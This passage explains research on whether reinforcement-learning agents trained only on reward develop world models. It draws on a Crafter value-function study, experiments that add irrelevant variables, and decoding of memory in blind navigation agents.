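In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested an agent for knowledge of specific rules. The agent played Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft, and learned through PPO with no auxiliary loss. It received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health changed. It observed a symbolic description of its surroundings and inventory and had no memory.

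Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond, then made versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. In 95.6% of cases, the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present. Random rankings would achieve this 25% of the time. They tested other rules in similar ways:

| Rule | Situations | Expected order held |
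|---|---|---|
| Diamond requires an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron requires a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A plant must be ripe before the agent eats it | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Nearby water matters most when thirst and health are worst | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Nearby food matters most when hunger and health are worst | 9,692 | 83.2% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains a world model. The diamond result shows that the value estimate depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe, not just on seeing a diamond. However, the test examines only the value output, so it doesn't show what a probe could decode from the hidden layers.

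The results also all come from a single training run, and the rules are closely tied to reward. An agent could pass the diamond test by learning to expect reward when a diamond is directly ahead and an iron pickaxe is in its inventory. It wouldn't have to represent what mining does to the map, or how the pickaxe would help with a diamond further away. P-learning, by contrast, uses values to recover where every action leads.

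One failure shows how hard such tests are to interpret. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but the value estimate was typically lower with the pickaxe than without it, even when stone was present. The agent still collected stone in every evaluation episode at that stage of training, so its policy could use the pickaxe. A full inventory seems to lower the value estimate because it signals that few rewards remain. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from early and late in an episode, the later inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes in 89.1% of cases. This effect can outweigh the benefit of a tool, so the agent may have learned a rule that doesn't show in its value estimate.

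### What reward leaves out

Agents trained on reward alone can evidently develop decodable maps, beliefs and plans. Those who think reward is sufficient can also argue that a value estimate has to reflect anything that changes future reward, which could be a great deal in a rich environment. The usual reply is that an agent trained this way retains only the information its task needs.

Lambrechts and colleagues tested this reply by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its normal observations. During training, the hidden state came to carry more information about the maze and less about the extra variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy.

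But with four irrelevant variables added, the hidden state still had more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. So training on reward favours relevant information without completely removing the rest.

The blind agents' memories were selective too. Wijmans and colleagues could decode where an agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different trip. The errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves. Forgetting these detours probably helped the second agent take shortcuts, but it also makes the memory an incomplete record of the building.

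The task's requirements also depend on the agent's senses and training environments. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera, the trained network scored 40.1% on overlap and an untrained one scored 42.9%. The trained network did better, 61.8% to 53.1%, on a second measure that gives equal weight to walkable and blocked areas. An agent that can look at a wall again has less need to remember it. Blind agents trained in a single building, with fixed coordinates, learned nearly perfect routes there but failed completely in new buildings. They could rely on routes stored in their weights, so they had little need to build a new map on each trip.

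This helps explain why the reward-only agent failed in the furnished room, where shapes and colours never affected its reward. A blind agent isn't separately penalised for collisions either, but detecting them helps it find a way around walls.

The claim that agents trained on reward alone retain only the information their task needs is hard to test if researchers decide what was needed after seeing what they can decode. Lambrechts and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the irrelevant variables before training. In Sokoban, researchers could run a similar test by giving each box a colour that never affects the reward, then comparing how well probes decode the colours before and after training.
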